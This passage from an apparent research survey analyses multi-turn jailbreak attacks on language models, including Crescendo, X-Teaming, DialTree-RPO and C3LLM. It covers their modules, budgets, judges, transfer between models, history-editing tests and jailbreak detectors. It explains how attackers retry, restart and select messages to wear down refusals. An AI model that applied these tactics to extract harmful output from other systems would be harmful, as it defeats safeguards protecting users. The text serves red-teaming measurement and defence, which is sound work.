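Wei and colleagues conclude that unnecessary history can hinder an attack, but their experiment doesn't establish whether it hinders the target's compliance or the attacker's writing. X-Teaming's attacker bases its messages on the conversation history, so a shorter history may lead it to abandon an approach that has stopped working. Novikova and colleagues separated the two effects by deleting turns from the target's context while keeping them in the attacker's history. The same arrangement would work here.

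X-Teaming, the most successful method, reached 33.9% of goals on GPT-5.6 Luna and 25.8% on Muse Glimmer, both recent models, compared with 95.6% on the older Llama 3.3. The attacker in every case was Qwen2.5 32B, a 2024 model, so the low rates may partly reflect a weak attacker.

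## MT-JailBench, which fixes budgets and judges and swaps attack components

X-Teaming's success rate varies widely with the test conditions. Rahman and colleagues reported success rates of up to 98.1% across leading models, including 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack in MT-JailBench with at most ten interactions with the target, and counted a success only when three judges agreed. Under these conditions, it succeeded on 59.8% of goals against GPT-4o and 25.2% against GPT-5. The different targets may explain part of the gap, but the benchmark's own comparisons show that budgets and judges alone can change a success rate by that much.

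MT-JailBench covers Crescendo, X-Teaming, ActorBreaker, FITD and Chain of Attack (CoA). FITD, short for "foot in the door", starts with a harmless request and escalates in small steps, while CoA plans a chain of messages that come steadily closer to the goal. In the main comparison, every attack had the same 159 HarmBench goals, at most five turns, and the same attacker model, Qwen2.5 32B. Every judge used GPT-4o.

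### Which modules act on a frozen context

The benchmark divides an attack into five modules. The strategy is the overall plan, which for the shop chatbot that must never name a rival might be to talk about the town's history. Prompt generation turns that plan into messages, and the evaluation function scores each reply. Flow control then determines whether the attack moves to the next turn, retries the current one, restarts from an earlier turn or stops. On a retry, prompt refinement rewrites the failed message.

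Retrying and refinement together select a query against a fixed context, as backtracking does. X-Teaming retries whenever a reply fails to beat the best score so far, so with three retries it can try up to four messages per turn. Crescendo, as Zhang and colleagues implement it, retries only when the judge gives the lowest score, which means a refusal. Prompt generation builds the context, because each accepted message and its reply join the history for the next turn. A restart discards that context and begins a new one.

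The modules don't match the two effects perfectly. One of FITD's refinement methods inserts an intermediate turn, which changes the context. A retry at turn two selects that turn's query but also affects the context for turn three.

After each turn, CoA's flow control compares the target's reply with the reply the target gives without any conversation history. It moves on only if the reply with history is closer to the goal than both the reply without history and the previous turn's reply. These scores would show how often the context helped, but Zhang and colleagues do not report them.

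### The effect of a smaller budget

Zhang and colleagues ran every attack with two budgets. The larger allowed up to 50 interactions and used search settings based on the original papers, such as five actors for ActorBreaker and ten strategies for X-Teaming. The smaller allowed ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. The table gives success rates in percent on two of the four targets, as scored by each attack's own judge and by all three judges together.

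| Target and attack | 50 interactions, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | 50 interactions, all judges | 10 interactions, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | | | |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |
| CoA | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| **GPT-5** | | | | |
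| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| CoA | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |

When each attack was scored by its own judge, ActorBreaker lost 34.0 percentage points on GPT-4o and CoA lost 35.2 on GPT-5. Crescendo's change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 5.0 across the four targets (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B).

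With the smaller budget, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming could not restart and build a different context. ActorBreaker's 50 interactions equal about five of the smaller runs. If those runs were independent and each succeeded on 30.8% of GPT-4o goals, at least one would succeed on 84% of goals. The observed rate was 64.8%, so new contexts helped a lot, but less than independence predicts, probably because some goals are much harder than others.

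Crescendo's result is more informative about frozen contexts, because its settings include no restarts with either budget. The smaller budget cut its retries from ten per turn to three but hardly changed its success rate, so extra attempts at the same point in the conversation apparently gained it little. However, Crescendo retries only after refusals and accepts vague or useless replies. An attacker that also retried after weak replies might have benefited more. The 5.0-point gain on GPT-4o, which is eight goals, is probably chance and gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

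The limit of ten interactions may also leave out some calls to the target. In MT-JailBench, an interaction consists of a message, a reply, a score and a flow-control decision. CoA also gets replies from the target without the conversation history, for comparison, and FITD checks whether the target refuses its opening message. Neither step is part of that sequence, and Zhang and colleagues removed FITD's checks from the later component tests for this reason.

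The interaction limit does not include calls to the attacker model, such as the three language model calls that X-Teaming's refinement uses for each rewrite. He and colleagues count attacker calls separately in their comparison of single-message attacks. The attack that needed the fewest target calls, 3.9 per goal on average, used many attacker calls to rewrite its messages before sending them.

### The effect of the judge

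For some attacks, requiring three judges to agree had an even larger effect than cutting the budget. With 50 interactions on GPT-4o, FITD fell from 86.8% to 17.6% and CoA from 92.5% to 49.1%, while Crescendo lost only 9.4 points.

Two of the judges, one from FITD and one from CoA, give yes-or-no verdicts. The third, which was the strictest, uses a five-point scale on which only a 5 counts as success. Success rates were usually similar under the FITD and CoA judges, but for FITD's own conversations, the rate under CoA's judge was less than half the rate under FITD's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge developed for one attack may be too closely fitted to it.

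Because all three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, they may share errors that their agreement cannot rule out. The test also favours Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, which used the five-point judge during their searches. An attack normally stops when its own judge reports a success, so FITD may have stopped at replies that the stricter judge rejected, with turns left to get better ones. The stricter judge accepted 17.6% of FITD's claimed successes, but FITD might have done better if that judge had guided it from the start.

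One way around this is to use the same judge for every attack, both during the search and afterwards. Novikova and colleagues used one fixed judge for all the methods they compared, including Crescendo and GOAT.

### The ranking under common conditions

On GPT-5, CoA had the highest success rate and Crescendo the lowest when each attack had 50 interactions and used its own judge. With ten interactions and all three judges, X-Teaming came first at 25.2% and Crescendo second at 18.3%. Crescendo led on the other three targets, with 67.3% on GPT-4o, 63.5% on Llama 3 70B and 45.9% on Llama 3 8B.

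X-Teaming was second on all three, between 4.4 and 7.5 points behind. Those margins are only seven to twelve goals, and Crescendo's result on GPT-4o unexpectedly rose by eight goals when the budget fell, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Their lead over the other attacks is much clearer on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, where it is at least 15 points.

The ranking also depends on the budget the tester chooses. With 50 interactions and all three judges, X-Teaming led on every target and beat Crescendo by 14.5 points on Llama 3 70B. Crescendo retries only after refusals and never restarts, so it could use the whole budget only when the target refused often. A fairer comparison would rerun Crescendo on each goal until it had used as many interactions as X-Teaming.

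X-Teaming was also ahead of ActorBreaker after five turns on all six targets that Wei and colleagues tested. But when they continued the failed attacks from the full conversation, X-Teaming used almost three times as many target calls per goal as ActorBreaker for the same number of turns.

### Swapping components

To find out which modules matter most, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and replaced its modules with those of the other attacks. They began with prompt generation, kept the best version, and then did the same for refinement and flow control. The target was GPT-4o, with five turns, three retries per turn and at most 20 interactions.

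Replacing Crescendo's prompt generator with any of the others lowered its success rate substantially, while changes to refinement and flow control had more moderate effects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompt generation accounts for most of the variation between attacks. They note that the two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after reading the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance.

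The swaps required simplifications that may have weakened the other generators. CoA normally writes several chains and selects one, and FITD normally merges several planned conversations, but in the component test each could write only one.

The best combination used Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Zhang and colleagues call it CrescendoX and tested it on 21 targets, with the five-point judge and the same limits. It beat both source attacks on 19 of them. The averages across all 21 targets give three of the four possible combinations:

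| | Crescendo's refinement and flow control | X-Teaming's refinement and flow control |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo's generator | 55.5% | 71.0% |
| X-Teaming's generator | not reported | 50.7% |

X-Teaming's retry handling added 15.6 points when used with Crescendo's generator, and the generator added 20.4 points when used with X-Teaming's retry handling, so the modules that act on a frozen context mattered almost as much as the generator in this comparison. On GPT-4o, where the original swaps took place, they mattered more, adding 5.7 points compared with 2.5 for the generator. The claim that generation dominates may therefore rest largely on how poorly the generators that plan in advance performed.

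The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where plain Crescendo did best. On Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of goals, CrescendoX on 24.5% and X-Teaming on 3.1%. The generator made the larger difference there, and X-Teaming's retries may have slightly lowered the success rate.

Good flow control may help partly by keeping refusals out of the target's context. Dou and Yang (2026), in *AJAR*, found 47 goals that X-Teaming reached in their framework but not in its original implementation. In 36 of these, the attack had deleted at least one turn before succeeding.

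The best multi-turn combination, CrescendoX, does not establish that a long context is necessary. It achieved 38.7% of goals on GPT-5 with up to 20 interactions. He and colleagues report 85% on GPT-5 for a single-message attack with 20 target calls, also using GPT-4o as a five-point judge. The goals and model settings may differ, so the 46-point gap does not measure the effect of context. But it shows why a multi-turn attack needs to be compared with a strong baseline that uses no context.

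### Many runs from one strategy

Crescendo uses one general strategy for every goal, while X-Teaming writes a list of different strategies. To test whether that list is needed, Zhang and colleagues ran each generator up to 15 times on the goals it had not yet reached. Both generators used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Crescendo's generator relied on highly random sampling to vary its conversations, and X-Teaming's received a new strategy for each run.

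Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more gradually to a similar level. An attacker can therefore get enough variety by repeatedly sampling from one good strategy, at least on the tested models.

MT-JailBench also measured how similar the attacker's messages were across runs, where higher values mean more similar text. On GPT-4o, opening messages had an average similarity of 0.81 with Crescendo's generator and 0.77 with X-Teaming's. Averaged over all turns, the values were 0.82 and 0.81. X-Teaming's strategies produced more varied openings, but the later messages were about as similar as Crescendo's. The measure doesn't cover the target's replies, which could still have made the contexts quite different.

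Each run builds a new context and writes new queries for it, so the improvement over 15 runs could come from better contexts, better queries, or both. Dropping a goal after its first success also makes it impossible to estimate how often the same generator would succeed again. Some later successes may be false, because judge errors accumulate over repeated runs.

### An experiment on the final query alone

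The generator swaps do not show whether context or the final query matters more, because "prompt generation" covers both. Replacing Crescendo's generator with CoA's changes every message, including the final query, as well as the target's replies. Crescendo's generator might be better because it builds more useful contexts, writes better final queries, or writes queries that make better use of what the target has already said.

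Other evidence on Crescendo supports a role for context but does not settle the question. A USENIX article about the attack reports that success remained likely after removing the most influential sentence from the context, and attributes this to the cumulative conversation rather than any single sentence. In the three-message conversation described earlier, however, removing the opening message made success much less likely. Both tests looked at the first word of the target's reply, and neither compared different ways of writing the final query after the same context.

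A direct test would hold the contexts fixed and change only the generator that writes the final query. Each of the five attacks would build a context for every goal, say two turns long, and the tester would save the full transcript. Each generator would then read every saved transcript and write ten final queries for it, without retries, using the same attacker model. Attacks that normally plan in advance would have to plan from the transcript. The results would form a five-by-five table, with a row for each source of contexts and a column for each generator.

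If success varied mainly between rows, the contexts would explain most of the difference between attacks. If it varied mainly between columns, the final queries would. If success were high only where the context and query came from the same attack, contexts and queries would depend on each other. A sixth row with no context would provide the baseline that MT-JailBench lacks.

The tester should include contexts from all goals, even those where the original attack failed. Saving only contexts from successful attacks would favour the generator that had already found a working query for them. PLAGUE came close to this design when it switched between GOAT and Crescendo, but it rebuilt the contexts for each version. Wei and colleagues' continuation experiment does the reverse, keeping the attacker fixed and changing the context it continues from.

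One reply per query would be enough to compare averages but not to identify reliable queries. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running each attack many times against the target and calculating a success rate for each attack. The method starts every run with no chat history, but a tester could apply it just as well after a saved transcript.

The number of target calls would be manageable. Ten queries for each of 25 combinations and 159 goals require 39,750 calls, plus those that build the contexts. The five attacks in MT-JailBench could already use that many on a single target, since each is allowed up to 50 interactions per goal.

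## Tests that edit the recorded history or reuse it on another model

Query selection keeps the context fixed and varies the final query. A tester can also do the reverse, keeping every user message, including the final query, and changing the target's earlier replies. If h′ is the edited context, the difference between p(h, q) and p(h′, q) shows how much the original replies contributed to the failure. (Effective-horizon replay also changes the context, but by removing early user messages.)

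EMBER's tennis conversation would suit such a test, because the attacker's last message exploits an apology from the target. A tester could replace the apology with a plain statement that Djokovic won, keep both of the attacker's messages, and check whether the target still retracts its answer.

### Replacing all the earlier replies

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li and colleagues edited replies in conversations about ordinary tasks such as coding, arithmetic and database queries. They measured task performance and did not test attacks, but red-teamers could use the same method.

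A simulated user revealed each of 627 task instructions piece by piece over several turns. All five models did worse this way than when they received the whole instruction at once. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop in score ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3 14B. A model's own replies could explain part of the drop, for example if the model guesses a missing detail early and keeps relying on that guess.

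Li and colleagues took the finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write a new final reply. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041).

This small average combines large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that require calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful code. Four of the models scored higher after the edit, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.149 lower. On tasks with a pass-or-fail score, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

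Some of those results might have changed without any edit. Li and colleagues compared the new final reply with the original one, not with a fresh reply to the unedited conversation. They set the temperature to 0, but results still varied across their repeat runs. Regenerating the final reply from the unedited conversation would show how many of the changes come from the edit.

The edit also makes the conversation much shorter, which could help by itself. As a control, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short replacements raised the score by 0.069 and the length-matched ones by 0.068. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length cannot explain the whole gain but could still have an effect about half as large. A long string of identical words is also unusual and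 may itself influence a model.

A similar control would be useful in red-teaming. Salmani and Lewis found fewer safe replies deeper into hostile conversations. Replacing the target's earlier replies with neutral ones of the same length could help show whether their content matters or only the amount of text.

### Editing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues used a method they call Turn Surgery to find out which replies matter. It replaces a single reply with "Acknowledged", keeps everything before it, and sends the recorded user messages that follow. The model generates a new answer to each one, so the result includes any effect the edited reply has through later replies.

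The researchers applied this to 237 conversations in which the model had clearly done worse than with the full instruction, making 1,440 valid edits. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of edits improved the final score, 10.8% lowered it and 57.6% made no difference. The average gain was 0.148. The position of the edited reply had little influence, and its distance from the end of the conversation had almost none.

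At least one edit helped in 63.7% of the conversations. Among the 157 with a pass-or-fail score, at least one edit turned failure into success in 48.4%. These are best-of-N figures, where N counts edits instead of queries. If a replay had a 10% chance of success regardless of the edit, six independent replays would succeed at least once in about 47% of conversations. The sample also contains only conversations that had gone badly, so a pass-or-fail score could only stay the same or improve. Replaying each unedited conversation six times would provide the missing baseline.

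Li and colleagues reran the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations twice. In 43 conversations, the edit had the same result in all three runs, whether it helped, hurt or made no difference. The largest effects therefore seem mostly real, but a single replay can be misleading.

In a red-team test, the same procedure could identify the reply an attack depends on. Suppose the shop chatbot first admits there are other shoe shops on the high street and later names one. If replacing the admission with a neutral reply usually prevents the failure, the developer should look at the admission as well as the final reply. But the result applies only to the recorded user messages. Li and colleagues note that a real user might have written something else after a different reply, and an attacker certainly could have.

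### Testing detectors with and without earlier messages

Many chat systems use a separate detector to flag harmful requests. Testers can replay recorded conversations to such a detector without calling the target model. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) describes a detector named JDPI, which converts text into a vector and compares its distances to typical harmful and benign examples. The paper compares JDPI reading only the current user message with JDPI reading all user messages so far.

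The recorded conversations contain only user messages. The attacks disguise some words with a cipher and spread the instructions over several turns. JDPI flags a conversation if it flags the text at any turn.

| Text that JDPI reads at each turn | Accuracy | Benign conversations flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 77.2% | 51.2% | 6.3% |
| All user messages so far | 89.3% | 22.0% | 4.2% |

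Most of the improvement came from a drop in false alarms, from 168 to 72 among 328 benign conversations. Part of the improvement may have occurred because Qiu and Li chose the detector's threshold using complete requests written as one message, which the accumulated messages resemble more closely than a fragment does. A second detector, a trained classifier using the same vectors, flagged every conversation in both conditions, so the benefit of history holds for one method on one dataset.

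Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found that history can also make detection worse. They tested GradSafe, which measures how a model's weights would have to change for it to be more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". Unsafe requests tend to call for similar changes. They scored windows of one or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score in each conversation.

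Sheta and colleagues measured performance by the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign conversation, where 0.5 is chance. On 537 attacks written by people, this probability was 0.98 with synthetic benign conversations and 0.76 with 2,000 real ones of similar length. A threshold chosen on the synthetic set flagged more than 90% of the real benign conversations. On the real conversations, single messages gave the best results, and performance declined as the window grew. The researchers think harmless messages dilute the signal from a harmful one.

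The attacks in Qiu and Li's data spread their requests over several messages, but history does not help detect all attacks of this kind. Sheta and colleagues also tested 149 successful Crescendo conversations, which build up their requests gradually. Detection from single messages was at chance, and with longer windows the attacks ranked below ordinary conversations. On a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, detection of the human-written attacks was close to chance, and using the full history worked better than using single messages. Whether a detector should read the history therefore depends on the detector, the attack and the model whose weights the detector uses.

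Neither study gave the detector the target's replies. Crescendo's messages refer to those replies, so a detector given only the user's messages lacks part of the request. Adding the recorded replies would be a natural next test.

### Showing one model's conversation to another

A tester can reuse a recorded attack on a new model by sending only the user messages or by supplying the whole transcript. With the whole transcript, the test measures how the new model reacts to a history containing replies it did not write and might never have produced.

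Suppose two shop chatbots, A and B, must never name a rival and receive the same questions about where people used to buy shoes. A describes a street with several shoe shops, while B says only that the town has changed a lot. The tester saves both conversations and sends the same final query to each chatbot after each history. In this invented case, the chatbots name a rival at the following rates:

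| | After A's conversation | After B's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40% | 10% |
| Chatbot B | 30% | 5% |

A tester who only shows A's conversation to B would measure a 30% failure rate and might conclude that B is almost as weak as A. In its own conversation, B fails only 5% of the time, because its guarded early answer contains little that the attacker can use. In the full table, the chatbots differ mainly in their early replies and much less in their responses to the final query.

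Both figures for B can be useful because they describe different attackers. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, distinguish a user of a chat window, who has to accept the model's replies, from a user of a programming interface, who may be able to edit them. The 5% applies to the first and the 30% to the second. A recorded history contains replies that some model gave, but an interface that accepts past turns also allows invented ones. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, found that attacks with invented histories, selected for success on one model, succeeded on others at rates from 15% to 90%.

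If the new target is an open-weight model, a tester could also calculate the probability that it would generate the recorded replies. A very low probability would mean that an attacker in a chat window is unlikely to reach that history by sending the same messages.

### Reusing only the user messages

Li, Han and colleagues published the best-known collection of recorded human attacks, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), in 2024. For most of it, experienced red-teamers had up to 30 minutes per attempt to make hardened versions of Llama 3 8B fail in an ordinary chat. The dataset contains 537 successful conversations, with 2,912 user messages in total.

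The researchers removed all model replies from MHJ before release, for safety reasons. Anyone who reuses MHJ must therefore let the new target answer each message, so a message written in response to one reply now follows a different one. The detector test by Sheta and colleagues avoids this because it needs only the user's messages.

Many of the messages still work on newer models. *MultiBreak* reports results from replaying the multi-turn MHJ conversations on five such models. With a GPT model as judge, the first try succeeded for 67.8% of conversations on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 70.1% on GPT-4.1-mini. Ten tries raised both figures to 82.9%.

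The rates depend heavily on the judge. With Llama Guard, a trained safety classifier, the first-try rates for the same two models were about 40%. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rate was 29.3% with Llama Guard and 4.8% with the GPT judge. On MultiBreak's own conversations, the GPT judge matched human labels for about 90% of replies from Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini but only 13.4% of those from the DeepSeek model, so its figures for the first two models are more reliable.

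Every MHJ conversation had succeeded once, but some would probably fail on a second try against their original target. If the replay rate on a new model is 70%, the change of model therefore probably doesn't explain the whole 30-point loss. Measuring how much of the loss comes from ordinary variation between replies would require a replay on the original target.

Language models wrote MultiBreak's message sequences in advance, without seeing the target's replies. On GPT-4.1-mini, 80.4% of the 10,389 sequences succeeded on the first try, according to the GPT judge. MultiBreak had kept sequences that worked across several models and judges, so this figure partly reflects that selection and would overstate how well a typical recorded attack transfers to another model.

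Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured transfer more directly in *SEMA*, which trains an attacker to write a whole sequence of user messages without seeing any replies. For SEMA and several other attacks, they calculated the percentage of sequences successful on one model that also succeeded on another. The table compares this with the percentage of all sequences that succeeded on the second model, using 159 HarmBench goals.

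| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, all sequences | Llama 3.1 8B, those that worked on Qwen2.5 3B | GPT-4.1-mini, all sequences | GPT-4.1-mini, those that worked on Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 70.6 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 88.6 |
| Crescendo | 34.0 | 60.0 | 47.8 | 76.9 |
| X-Teaming | 22.0 | 26.4 | 44.7 | 62.5 |
| GOAT | 4.4 | 8.3 | 29.6 | 66.7 |

SEMA has the highest transfer rates, but most of its sequences succeed on these models anyway. Its overall rate of 79.8% on GPT-4.1-mini implies that about 54% of the sequences that failed on Qwen2.5 3B still worked there. For Crescendo, success on the first model better predicts success on the second. Its sequences worked on Llama 3.1 8B 60% of the time if they had worked on Qwen2.5 3B, and only about 16% of the time if they had not. Some of that gap comes from the goals, since an easy goal tends to succeed on both models whatever the messages.

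Some cells in the table don't show transfer to an unfamiliar model. SEMA's attacker trained against Llama 3.1 8B. Crescendo and GOAT generated their messages in conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, so their results in the last two columns come from the same model whose replies shaped those messages. That may be why GOAT's rate is so much higher there than on Llama.

Messages written without seeing replies could transfer better because they don't refer to anything a particular model wrote. Feng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but SEMA also has a trained attacker, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. On the more resistant GPT-oss-20B, SEMA scored slightly higher than Crescendo on the HarmBench goals with one judge (39.0% to 35.2%) and tied with it at 15.1% with another.

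Reusing a trained attacker differs from reusing a recorded context because the attacker can write new messages for each target. Park and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-oss-20B and used it unchanged on GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With three attempts per goal, it succeeded on about 98% of goals against each model, averaged over three datasets and three judges. Experiments by He and colleagues showed that such transfer depends heavily on the training target, and that attackers trained against stronger targets generalize better. These results show that an attacker's skill can carry over to other models, but not whether a recorded context can.

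### Comparisons that change the query as well as the context

Recorded multi-turn attacks often serve as evidence that conversations are more dangerous than single messages. In the original MHJ tests, human attackers beat the combined results of six automated single-message attacks by 19 to 65 percentage points against three defenses. The human and automated attacks differed in skill, wording and time as well as number of turns, and Li, Han and colleagues themselves advise caution in comparing them.

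They also report that 91.6% of successful submissions on HarmBench goals used more than one turn. The red-teamers were free to use as many turns as they liked, so this does not show that a single message would have failed.

In MultiBreak's comparison, the final query changes along with the context because a separate model, ADV-LLM, writes the single-turn prompts. ADV-LLM's success rate also varies widely by target. In Feng and colleagues' tests on HarmBench goals, it was 69.2% against Llama 3.1 8B, 29.6% against GPT-4.1-mini and 0% against GPT-oss-20B. Against a target where ADV-LLM is weak, almost any successful multi-turn attack would make context look important.

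MultiBreak's largest reported gain, up to 44.8% for six-turn conversations, comes from the five harm categories with the lowest single-turn success rates. Categories that rank lowest do so partly by chance, so their success rates would tend to rise in a second test even if the extra turns had no effect.

Feng and colleagues varied the maximum number of turns when training SEMA's attacker and got the best results with seven. Each limit produced a different attacker, which could write different final messages as well as longer contexts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. A tester could isolate it using the messages already in MHJ or MultiBreak, by sending each conversation's last message to the same target with and without the earlier turns.

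## From one frozen conversation to trees and distributions of conversations

A test on one frozen context cannot show how the target would have behaved after a different opening, and if the opening was bad, extra final queries may achieve nothing. An attacker can instead select messages at every turn, building a tree of conversations by trying several openings and continuing each in several ways.

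Whether a second opening helps depends on how much the openings differ. In the earlier case, final queries succeed 40% of the time after half of the possible contexts and never after the other half. With six calls to the target, one opening followed by five final queries has a 46.1% chance of at least one success, while two openings with two final queries each have a 53.8% chance. But if every opening gave each final query the same 20% chance, the single opening would do better, at 67.2% against 59.0%, because the second opening would use a call without improving the context.

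### How DialTree-RPO grows and prunes a tree

*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) uses such trees to train an attacker. Each point in the tree is a state containing the goal, the conversation so far and the attacker's notes on strategy. The target receives only the conversation. The attacker samples four candidate messages from each state, and the target answers each one given the same history. Each state is therefore a frozen context with four candidate queries, and each reply creates a new state one turn deeper. A branch ends after five turns, or earlier if a safety classifier flags the target's reply as a failure.

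DialTree-RPO creates four branches from each state, which would produce 1,024 conversations after five turns without pruning. It drops messages that are in the wrong format or that a classifier labels off-topic. If more than 32 states remain at a turn, it keeps 32 at random. With this cap, a tree needs at most 340 calls to the target.

None of these rules ranks the valid branches by how promising they look, but the tree attack described in *RedTWIZ* (2025) does. It classifies the target's replies and cuts poorly performing branches to spend more effort on better ones. This may find a success sooner, but unlike random cuts, it makes the success rate on the surviving branches overstate how often the attacker's ordinary messages work.

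A path through the tree earns a training reward of 1 if the target fails on it and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, a version of the GRPO method that EMBER also uses, compares up to 32 paths for the same goal. If two paths share their first three turns, any difference in outcome must come from the later messages or from chance. EMBER's two-message training lacks this comparison.

Sharing turns also saves calls. With two branches per state, 62 calls produce 32 five-turn conversations, whereas 32 separate conversations would need 160. But the branched conversations are not independent. Each of the two opening messages is shared by 16 conversations, so one bad opening can spoil all 16.

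### How much the tree adds to the attacker's success

Guo and colleagues use the tree only in training. During testing, the attacker holds one conversation of up to five turns per goal, without branching, so the results are ASR@1. They trained the attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 500 goals against Llama 3.2 1B, then tested it on 200 HarmBench goals against twelve other targets. They counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the highest of five harm scores.

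DialTree-RPO's average success rate was 81.5%, compared with 37.3% for X-Teaming, the best of eight other attacks. Its lowest rates were 53.5% on GPT-oss-20B and 71% on Claude Sonnet 4, where no other attack exceeded 26%. These results allowed only one attempt, which puts X-Teaming at a disadvantage because it normally works through several plans. With five attempts on four of the targets, X-Teaming reached 78.9% of goals and DialTree-RPO reached 99.5%.

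The trained attacker needed only 2.79 calls per goal on average across ten targets. That figure excludes training calls. The published settings allow up to 1.7 million of these, though they all went to a small model that takes little compute to run.

Training on trees accounts for only a small part of the lead over X-Teaming. In a smaller experiment with 200 training goals and two branches per state, Guo and colleagues also trained an attacker on separate conversations. Over ten targets, the attacker trained on trees averaged 77.3% and the one trained on separate conversations averaged 68.8%, while X-Teaming had averaged 40.8% on the same ten. The gain from the tree ranged from zero on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 16.5 percentage points on Grok-4.

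Chance in training could explain part of that gain. Across five training runs of DialTree-RPO, the standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 points on five commercial models. The results on the ten targets are also not independent, because all ten faced the same two trained attackers.

Pruning mattered more than branching. On three open-weight targets, the average success rate was 76.2% with the tree and all pruning rules, 66.3% with pruning but no tree, and 51.2% with the tree but without the format and topic rules. A tree produces more of whatever the attacker writes, including malformed or off-topic messages, which then take up places among the 32 training conversations.

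Success rose as the number of branches per state increased from one to two to four. Guo and colleagues also measured text overlap between the training conversations, where a lower score means more variety. The score was 0.554 with one branch, 0.221 with two and 0.160 with four, but rose to 0.269 with eight. More branches apparently stop adding variety once the attacker begins to repeat itself.

These results concern training, so they do not show how many more failures a tester would find by trying four candidates per turn instead of two. Measuring this would require running the tree search during the test. DialTree-RPO allows this, but Guo and colleagues did not use it, to limit the number of calls to each target.

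### What selection at every turn makes harder to measure

A successful path through a tree is harder to interpret than a success after one frozen context, because the attacker selected every message on the path. The success might depend on the opening, on the last message, or only on the large number of paths tried.

A saved tree contains some of the missing information. The tester can compare queries that follow the same state, and can compare the average success rates of different states at the same depth. But with only four queries per state and one reply to each, much of the variation would be due to chance. Guo and colleagues do not report these comparisons.

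A tree also creates more chances for judge errors. The safety classifier that ends branches in DialTree-RPO wrongly flagged 27% of harmless requests in one benchmark and 7.2% in another. Those benchmarks tested requests, not replies, so the rates are only a rough guide, but even at the lower rate, a tree with up to 340 replies could contain many false successes. The final test uses GPT-4o as a separate judge, which keeps the classifier's errors out of the reported success rates, but those errors still affect what the attacker learns.

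### C3LLM and random walks on a graph of queries

A tester can also sample whole conversations according to a fixed rule instead of searching. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) does this with a method named C3LLM, which estimates the probability that a randomly drawn conversation leads to what the researchers call a catastrophic reply.

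For each harmful goal, language models write a pool of related but less direct queries, and the researchers keep 100 of them as the points of a graph. Two queries are connected if their text-similarity score is between 0.4 and 0.8, so that connected queries have related subjects but are not near-copies. For the shop chatbot that must never name a rival, a question about where people bought shoes in the 1990s might connect to one about which high-street shops have closed, but not to one about the weather.

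Each conversation uses five different queries, and the target answers them afresh in order. C3LLM draws the sequences in four ways:

- The random method picks queries without regard to the connections, and puts a known jailbreak prompt in front of each one with a probability of 20%.
- The plain path method picks the last query from the whole pool, then walks backwards along the connections to choose the earlier ones.
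- The targeted path method works in the same way, but picks the last query only from those most similar to the goal.
- The adaptive method walks forwards. After an answer, it gives steps towards the goal 2.5 times the weight of steps away from it, and after a refusal it does the opposite.

GPT-4o then also judges whether any of the five replies reveals the harmful information. Wang and colleagues draw 50 conversations for each goal and method and calculate a 95% confidence interval from the number of successes. A pool of 100 queries allows about nine billion sequences of five, but 50 draws are still informative because the interval's width depends on the number of draws, not the number of possible sequences.

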